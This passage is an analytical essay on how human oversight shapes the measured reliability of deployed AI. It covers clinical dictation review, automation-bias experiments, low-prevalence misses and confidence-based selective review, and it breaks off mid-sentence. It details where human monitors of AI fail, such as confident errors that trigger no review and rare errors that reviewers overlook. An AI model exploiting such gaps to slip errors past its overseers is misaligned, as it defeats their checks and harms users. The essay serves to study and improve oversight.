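# How human oversight affects the measured reliability of deployed AI

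## The model's errors and the errors that reach the user

People oversee many AI systems in everyday use by checking their output, correcting it, or stepping in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that monitors an AI system and intervenes to reduce the risks of using it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed teams that run AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the teams that described their evaluation methods relied on people to judge whether the output was correct. A reliability figure from such a deployment therefore measures the software and its supervisors together, and the software alone may be much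 less reliable.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports error rates before and after human review for 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made a reference transcript from the audio and compared every version with it. The software's drafts had 7.4 errors per 100 words, the transcriptionists' versions had 0.4, and the signed notes had 0.3. At least one error that could plausibly affect the patient's care appeared in 63.6% of the software's drafts and 7.8% of the signed notes. The true counts are probably a little higher, because in a test on 33 notes each of the two annotators missed about a fifth of the errors that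 the other marked.

Someone who read only the signed notes would think the software was excellent. Speech recognition has improved since. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and medicine, cites a test on dictated orthodontic records in which the best commercial system got 5.4% of words wrong, slightly better than the usual benchmark of about 6% for professional human transcribers. But the studies it reviews still treat AI-written notes as drafts for a clinician to approve, so the error rate of the software's draft is still separate from that of the approved note.

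### The terms

The *unassisted error rate* is the share of cases the AI would get wrong if nobody checked, corrected or helped it. The *delivered error rate* is the share of cases still wrong when they reach the user, after human oversight. An *intervention* is any human act that changes what the AI does or delivers, such as an edit, a takeover or an answer to a request for help.

Human interventions can remove errors or add them. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that a human notices and corrects. A doctor who spots the wrong drug in a draft but replaces it with another wrong drug has not caught the error in this sense. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found one invented statement, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from the drafts,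 and all but the least experienced removed the statement. The catch rate was five in six, but a single error is far too little to generalise from.

A *wrongful correction* is a human change that makes a correct AI output wrong. People who edit text all day will make some. In the dictation study, one transcriptionist typed "hom" for the doctor's "him" while editing a draft.

### Four forms of oversight

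People can intervene in an AI's work at different points, and the timing largely determines which errors they can catch and what evidence remains afterwards.

The transcriptionists did *review before release*, in which a person examines a finished output before anyone relies on it. The *review share* is the fraction of cases reviewed this way. A reviewer can catch any error that is recognisable from the output and the available sources. Omissions are harder to spot than invented content because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. They are also more common, according to the rates O'Kane and colleagues cite: 3.45% of transcript sentences for omissions and 1.47% of note sentences for invented content.

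Review before release leaves both a draft and a final text, which provide a lot of information about the reviewer's changes. Comparing them can mislead, though, because not every edit corrects an error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians who fixed names and dosages, but also turned long paragraphs into bullet lists and moved surgical history under its own heading. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* adds billing and legal scrutiny to the reasons for editing. If a draft is unchanged, the reviewer may have read it and found it correct, or may not have read it. In the dictation study, 16 of the signed notes still contained the blank that transcriptionists leave for the doctor to fill in where a word is unintelligible. Even an attentive reader may let errors through because of *automation bias*, the tendency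 to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

*Continuous watching* means that a person observes the system while it acts and can stop it or take over. The standard example is the *safety driver*, who does this from inside a vehicle with an automated driving system. A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to human driving, whether the person or the system starts it. Programmers who supervise coding agents do much the same thing as safety drivers. The watcher can correct only those errors that become visible while there is still time to act. A subtly wrong line of code in a long session, for example, may look fine to the programmer watching. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that human judgment helps with self-driving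 cars if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that allows it.

Continuous watching leaves only a log of interventions, which omits the errors the watcher missed. The log doesn't show what the AI would have done next, so some of the takeovers may have been unnecessary. People also step in for reasons that have little to do with mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by apparent cause. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone.

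With *help on request*, the system stops and asks a person a question. Claude Code does this, and so do driverless cars through *remote assistance*, in which off-site staff answer a vehicle's questions or suggest what it should do, without steering it. The question has to be triggered by a *routing signal*, the measure (such as the AI's stated confidence) that decides which cases go to a person. Errors that the signal doesn't flag never reach a person who could help. An AI that is wrong but confident sends no question, so the log of questions and answers doesn't record the mistake. The EDPS considers it a flawed assumption about oversight that automated systems will hand over their unusual cases.

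The human's answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a prompt to remote assistance asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. This was a wrongful correction, because the car had correctly stopped and the worker's answer led it to drive on.

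*Checks afterwards* come too late for a person who has already received a wrong result, unless somebody can still reverse it. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for monitoring across many cases that leads to retraining or redesign. This monitoring can reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as a model's accuracy drifting or one group of people being treated worse than another. It lowers the delivered error rate mostly by lowering the AI's own error rate in future.

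How well human checks record a system's errors depends on how the checker picks the cases. Complaints cover only the errors that users noticed and reported. A *random audit* is a careful check of cases chosen by chance, including cases that nobody flagged, so it can be used to estimate the error rate across all cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling a set share of decision logs, for instance 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. Pan and colleagues found teams that send low-confidence outputs to experts and also sample some of the high-confidence ones at random. An audit of final outputs measures the delivered error rate. To learn the unassisted error rate, the auditor needs the AI's output from before anyone changed it, and even that may not be enough if the system had help while producing it.

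### The basic equation

Write *e* for the unassisted error rate, *d* for the catch rate, and *f* for the rate of wrongful correction, meaning the share of the AI's correct outputs that people make wrong. Then:

**delivered error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

The first term covers the cases the AI got wrong. People correct a fraction *d* of these, and the remaining 1 − *d* reach the user. The second term covers the cases the AI got right, which are 1 − *e* of the total. People turn a fraction *f* of these into errors. The equation treats every case as either right or wrong. It also defines *d* as a fraction of all the AI's errors, so errors in outputs that nobody reviews count as missed.

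Raising *d* usually raises *f* as well. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person weighs uncertain evidence until there is enough to justify acting. A reviewer who acts on thinner evidence will tend to catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs.

In the dictation study, the drafts contained 8,161 errors and the signed notes 328, a net reduction of 96%. The editors also introduced a few errors of their own, so their catch rate was slightly higher than 96%. The reduction also depends on the unit counted. The number of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 138 to 17, a reduction of 88%.

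Now take two imaginary systems and set *f* to zero.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 50% |
| AI errors in 1,000 cases | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer puts right | 95 | 5 |
| Errors that reach users | 5 | 5 |
| Delivered error rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Error rate with the reviewer gone | 10% | 1% |

Users of A and B encounter errors at the same rate, but without reviewers, A's error rate would be ten times B's. An AI that is wrong half the time, with a reviewer who catches 99% of its errors, also delivers a 0.5% error rate, as does an AI that is wrong in 0.5% of cases and has no reviewer. A published figure of 0.5% fits all of these cases, so readers can infer that the AI or its reviewers perform well, but they can learn little about how often the AI errs without review.

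The two systems also differ in how much they depend on the reviewer's performance. If the catch rate drops by five percentage points in each, A's delivered error rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, while B's rises only from 0.5% to 0.55%.

Reviewers can also add errors by wrongly changing correct outputs. They reduce the total number of errors only if they fix more than they create, or *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*. In system A, the reviewer could spoil as many as one correct output in ten and still slightly reduce the total. In system B, the limit is about one in 200. So as an AI gets better, a careless reviewer becomes harder to justify, at least if all errors are equally bad. Some evidence supports this concern. *READY or Not (2026)*, a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.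 The paper therefore treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, or else to state openly as an assumption.

### Who can rely on the combined figure

For a user who gets the whole system, the right measure is the rate of errors that reach them. A patient needs the signed note to have the right dose, whether it was the software or the transcriptionist that got it right. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum takes a similar view in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), which calls for assessing the human-AI team in its intended setting "rather than just the device in isolation". This seems like common sense for any tool, but the same principles also call for telling users how the model itself performs and what its known limits are.

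The EDPS takes a stricter view in its checklist. It considers a system's design deficient if the system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, and says nobody should put such a system into production until the risks are under control. By this rule, a low error rate after human review doesn't make up for a high one before it. The rule is persuasive for decisions about benefits or criminal suspects, because people would be harmed each time reviewers missed an error, but it is too strict as a general rule. The dictation software would fail it, since 96% of its drafts contained an error. Yet the signed notes had only 0.3 errors per 100 words, while an earlier study by Zhou's group found 0.45 in notes that clinicians typed, though the two sets of notes are only roughly comparable.

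The combined figure misleads anyone deciding whether to deploy the AI elsewhere or reduce the oversight. Both health systems in the dictation study used the same software. The drafts had 7.6 errors per 100 words at the first and 6.6 at the second, a difference that could be due to chance. In the signed notes, the first had the lower rate, 0.2 compared with 0.6, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A third hospital that bought the software because of the 0.2 rate would not get the first system's transcriptionists with it.

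Many hospitals were also reducing human oversight by adopting systems in which doctors edit the software's draft themselves, without a transcriptionist. In the study, doctors removed a net 29% of the errors that transcriptionists had left. If they had removed only that share from the raw drafts, the signed notes would have had about 5 errors per 100 words instead of 0.3. Doctors would probably have done better, because raw drafts contain many obvious mistakes that transcriptionists normally remove first, but it is impossible to work out how much better from the signed notes.

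## What human reviewers catch and miss

A direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors in an AI's output and count how many the reviewers find. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method with three language-model agents that score teaching videos on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, some of which included scores the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers recorded how far they agreed with each one and could revise their own scores. The analysis used 26 of the planted errors, all recognisable from the video alone.

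The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that the AI got right. They disagreed with 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% compared with 40%).

Conditions favoured the experts, because the instructions warned them to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them, and the researchers left out errors that took outside knowledge to recognise. A reviewer who lacks that knowledge may be unable to catch such errors. One video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched it without the AI. The AI flagged this mistake, but if it hadn't, the experts would probably have missed it too.

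A reviewer can also disagree with an error without correcting it. The experts changed their own scores in 21% of the ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17% of those where it was correct. Disagreeing without making a change did little harm in the experiment, because experts could keep their earlier scores. But in a workplace where the AI's score stands unless someone edits it, the error would remain. The 44% therefore measures how often the experts noticed errors, and the share caught in such a workplace could be lower.

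### Automation bias

Radiologists in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues caught even fewer errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologist's rating was the final result, so a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a caught error. Inexperienced radiologists caught 19.8% of the errors, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggestion was right, these groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly.

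Because the AI product was simulated, the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not the catch rate at any hospital. Still, the gap between 80% and 20% is far too large to be explained by a lack of skill at reading mammograms.

People who do a task well alone may still fail to notice when an AI does it badly. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. Some saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention. With the most accurate predictions, participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they performed 96% to 120% worse. Reviewers should have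 been most useful in the cases that the algorithm predicted poorly but nurses handled easily on their own. When nurses saw a misleading prediction, however, they misjudged these cases too. Adding notes that highlighted the relevant vital signs made no significant difference.

So a reviewer's accuracy without the AI doesn't tell us the catch rate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry across a wider range of work. "Complementarity" means that people and AI make different errors, so combining them could beat either alone. The researchers tested the language model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on 1,886 questions covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. For the questions on which the model was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a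 short explanation.

Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy on these difficult questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could easily be chance. The improvement therefore came mainly from people adopting the model's correct answers, which does not increase the share of its errors they catch. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. They were lay people, however, and specialists might have overruled the model more successfully.

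Doctors also seem to be swayed by faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unmodified advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since that difference is averaged over all six cases, the loss on the three with faulty advice was probably larger.

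These experiments may exaggerate what happens in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's content. But this is weak evidence about the catch rate, because the notes would also look alike if the doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot.

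### Rare errors

Another problem for reviewers of a good AI is that there are few errors to find. When people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, they miss a larger share of targets if targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

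People may miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Attention probably also plays a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

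A higher threshold typically also reduces false alarms, so both *d* and *f* in the basic equation fall when errors become rare.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce the share of cases missed. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the majority vote of seven students missed an even larger share.

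If each reviewer independently has probability *p* of spotting a given target, a majority of three spots it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when *p* is below it. At an individual catch rate of 49%, a majority vote of three reviewers catches about 48.5% of targets. Requiring only one objection would catch far more but also multiply the false alarms.

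A reviewer's catch rate can therefore fall because the AI has improved. Suppose, for illustration, that Wolfe's figures carried over to AI review and that reviewers never changed a correct output to a wrong one. If the AI is wrong in 50% of cases, the reviewer catches 93% of its errors, and the error rate after review is 3.5%. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer catches only 70% of its errors, and the error rate after review is 0.3%. The AI's own error rate has fallen by a factor of 50, but the error rate users see has fallen by a factor of about 12.

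The 70% figure is only a rough guide, because checking a letter or a line of code differs from searching an image, but the direction of the effect matters for interpreting the experiments. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the later mammography cases and half of the advice given to the doctors in the faulty-advice group. In EduPanel's analysis, planted errors were about a quarter of the scores. A deployed AI may be wrong much less often, and its reviewers may then catch a smaller share of its errors than people did in these tests.

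Whether feedback helps depends on how often it leads reviewers to expect a target. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because this kept confirming that targets were rare. Epping and colleagues used feedback to reduce misses in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. The labellers also received feedback on images with known answers, which were mixed in with the rest. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when 50% of the feedback images showed such cells than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

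### Experience, time and first impressions

In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers caught fewer than half of the errors, but more than twice the share that inexperienced readers caught. Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, both with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3% either way. Each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

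Morey and colleagues report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professional searchers and novices in how rarity shifted their thresholds. Experience seems to help reviewers recognise that a particular finding looks wrong, but there is little reason to expect it to cancel the effect of rarely seeing an error.

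There is less direct evidence on time pressure. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which draws on earlier research, lists high workload, complex tasks and limited time among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. Limited time and difficulty of checking are closely related, since a reviewer with four minutes can't finish a check that takes ten. In visual search, though, Caruso and colleagues found that time limits did not significantly affect the shift in threshold.

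It is also unclear whether reviewers should form a view before they see the AI's answer. In principle this should help, because they can then notice where they disagree with the AI instead of having to look for a reason to doubt it. The anchoring on first suggestions that Xu and colleagues observed is consistent with this. EduPanel's experts scored every video before seeing the AI's scores, but the study can't confirm the benefit because it had no comparison group that saw those scores from the start.

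Xu and colleagues also tried a method in which the AI split each question into parts and sent the uncertain ones to a person. The lopsided benefit disappeared, and they attribute this to participants not having seen the model's answers. But elsewhere they describe participants as seeing the AI's proposed answers, so it is hard to know what the result shows. Judging first also means the person does the whole task again, so the AI saves little work.

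### When the combination beats both partners

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that *READY or Not* cites, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result bears closely on review before release.

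The average hides a sharp split. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better partner. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
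|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

The kind of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations showed a loss when people chose between fixed options (−0.27) and did significantly better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative tasks was 0.19, but there were few such results, so the true effect could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets the person and the AI each do the part they do best, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both did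 the whole task, and the person then picked an answer. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. The October 2026 version of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. Many studies of human-AI teams therefore can't show whether the person improved or worsened the AI's results.

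Some combinations of human and AI work even when the AI is better at the task than the person. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested one on debt-collection cases from Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued when the other side doesn't respond, so a court official may be the only person who checks the claim. The researchers built an assistant that assessed whether a case met each of seven legal requirements and cited supporting passages in the court file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it.

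Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it, and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but relied on some. On six of the seven requirements, assisted students were more accurate than either unaided students or the assistant alone. For the date of the last payment, assisted students scored 88%, the assistant alone 87% and unaided students 78%. Assisted students led the assistant alone by only one to three points on each of the six, and these differences were not statistically significant. The assistant alone did best on the seventh requirement, which compared the sums requested in two documents.

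The most likely reason these reviewers did better than the nurses or the mammogram readers is that they could check the AI's answer quickly. If the assistant stated that the last payment was in December 2022, the student could open the cited page and look. A radiologist given a wrong suggestion has no such page to consult and must judge the image again. The students had also received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes per case. The court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes, so their catch rate with the same assistant might well be lower.

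### Wrongful corrections

When a combination does worse than the AI alone, people must be losing some of the AI's correct answers. The basic equation shows how this happens. Suppose a reviewer overrides the AI in a fraction *r* of cases, with no sense of which outputs are wrong, and gets a fraction *h* of these replacement answers wrong. The catch rate *d* is then *r*(1 − *h*), the rate of wrongful correction *f* is *rh*, and the equation simplifies to:

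**delivered error = (1 − r)e + rh**

The combined error rate of the AI and its reviewer is a weighted average of their individual error rates. On average, overrides lower the combined rate if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI and raise it if the AI is more accurate.

Take an imaginary AI that is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer who would be wrong in 20%. If the reviewer overrides at random in a fifth of all cases, the delivered error rate rises to 8%. But a reviewer who is no more accurate can still be useful by choosing well when to step in:

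| Per 1,000 cases | Random overriding | Selective overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs overridden (out of 50) | 10 | 30 |
| Errors put right | 8 | 24 |
| Correct AI outputs overridden (out of 950) | 190 | 20 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 38 | 4 |
| Errors that reach users | 80 | 30 |
| Delivered error rate | 8% | 3% |

The second reviewer nearly halves the AI's error rate, even though that reviewer working alone is wrong four times as often as the AI. The example assumes that the reviewer does as well on the cases the AI got wrong as on the others. This assumption is generous, because those cases may be hard for everyone. The AI was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of the questions that Xu and colleagues used.

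If reviewers override the AI at random, the final error rate always lies between the AI's and their own. The hotel-review result fits this pattern: the AI was wrong 27% of the time, people 45% and the two together 31%, as would happen if people had replaced the AI's answer with their own in a random 22% or so of cases. In the bird task, the combined error rate of 10% was below both the AI's 27% and people's 19%, which random overriding can't explain, so people must have been selective about which answers they overrode.

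Suppose that experts changed the AI's score every time they disagreed with it, and that each change either corrected a planted error or made a correct score wrong. With EduPanel's figures of 44% for *d* and 10% for *f*, review would reduce total errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 18.5% of cases. If the AI was wrong in 5% of cases, review would raise the delivered error rate to 12.3%. Real reviewers would do less damage, because they would drop many of their objections after a second look.

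Doctors may also reject correct answers from a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of the doctors had access to a language model. Doctors with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors with access must have rejected good advice or never obtained it. Only rejecting good advice is a wrongful correction, and the scores don't show how often each happened.

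### Human oversight as a legal safeguard

Lawmakers often require human oversight without requiring evidence that it works. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, criticised this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require of them, and that the policies therefore give false assurance. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person is nominally in charge, and that person takes the blame when it fails. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show that the proposed oversight is effective before they rely on it. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

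Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known rule of this kind, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. As passed in 2024, the Act required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this by up to 16 months.

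On the evidence so far, knowing about AI's faults gives reviewers only weak protection against its errors. The doctors in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its faults, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the drop might have been larger without the training, but the training plainly didn't solve the problem. Morey and colleagues object that Article 14 calls for human oversight but doesn't examine how AI changes the overseer's decisions.

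The main reply to Green is that review works better when it is well designed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's typical accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings came from three other language models, so part of the gain may come from those models, and a hospital that copied the design would also need to know how often they miss errors.

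Feedback on outcomes may also improve how well people work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when people received both explanations and feedback, but tended to do worse when people received only explanations. This compares different studies, so other differences between them could explain the result.

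These results weaken Green's claim that people can't do the job, but they support the demand for evidence. The Los Angeles court already had people reviewing default judgments, without any AI. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, and the court had granted all six. In the experiment, law students with a checklist and more time rejected 73% of cases with such defects without AI, and 82% with the assistant. There were only 11 of these cases, so the percentages are rough, but the students made most of the improvement over the court's record without AI.

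## Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Reviewing every output takes a lot of staff time. If the AI is good, reviewers spend most of that time reading correct answers, and they tend to miss a larger share of the few errors. *Selective review* limits human checks to the cases that seem doubtful. After the AI finishes a case, software compares a routing signal, such as the AI's stated confidence in its answer, with a threshold. If the signal is below the threshold, a person checks the case and confirms or changes the result. Otherwise the result goes out unreviewed.

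Selective review starts after the AI has finished, whereas a driverless vehicle sends a request for help partway through a trip. Changing the review threshold therefore doesn't change the AI's work, so researchers can run the AI once on cases with known answers and calculate how every possible threshold would have performed.

### The formula and its ceiling

Let *c* be the share of cases accepted without review, *a* the success rate among those cases, and *h* the success rate of the reviewed cases once the reviewer has finished. Out of 1,000 cases, 1,000*c* skip review and 1,000*ca* of these are right. The other 1,000(1 − *c*) go to a person, and 1,000(1 − *c*)*h* of these end up right. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives the reliability *R* of the whole system:

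**R = c·a + (1 − c)·h**

The delivered error rate is 1 − *R*.

The AI's unassisted accuracy affects *R* only through *a*, which also depends on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a hypothetical AI is right in 80% of cases, and 30% of cases go to reviewers, who get 95% of them right. If the signal is useless, the AI is no more accurate on the accepted cases than it is overall, so *a* is 80% and *R* is 84.5%. If the signal sends every error to a reviewer, *a* is 100% and *R* is 98.5%.

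The formula can also be written as *R* = *h* − *c*(*h* − *a*). If *a* is lower than *h*, then *R* is lower than *h* unless people review every case. In that case, a company whose reviewers get 90% of cases right can't reach 95% by reviewing more. *R* can exceed *h* if accepted answers are right more often than reviewed ones, which could happen with a very accurate AI that sends people only the hardest cases.

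### The READY study

*READY or Not*, which the AI company Scale AI published in September 2026, uses this formula to work out how much review 16 AI agent systems would need. The test cases were 750 clinical audits from the benchmark in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In each one, an agent searches a real patient's hospital record to answer a question about past care, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no, "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", and states its confidence as a percentage, which *READY or Not* uses to decide which cases would go to a person.

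The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that needed the least review to reach the target reliability plus a margin of five percentage points. For a target of 76%, they aimed for 81%. They then applied the same threshold to the second half.

For a system to qualify, the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability in the second half had to reach the target. This bound is roughly the lowest reliability still compatible with the results. The researchers used it because a system could score above 76% by luck. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the margin, but only 46% did without it.

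Nobody reviewed the cases that fell below the threshold. The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of them right, so *h* is 0.90 in all of these results:

| System | Unassisted accuracy (first half) | Share reviewed | Reliability (second half) | Lower bound | Qualified at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
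| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to reach 81%. The difference comes from the routing signal, which was each system's stated confidence. If the researchers had picked cases for review at random, the formula implies that both systems would have needed about half of their cases reviewed. Using stated confidence cut this to about 30% for Sonnet 5 but only to 39% for GPT-5.4. The accuracy gap was wider across all 750 cases, where Chatrath and colleagues report 73.9% for Sonnet 5 and 71.1% for GPT-5.4.

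Sonnet 5's results also show how many errors skip review. Putting its second-half figures into the formula gives:

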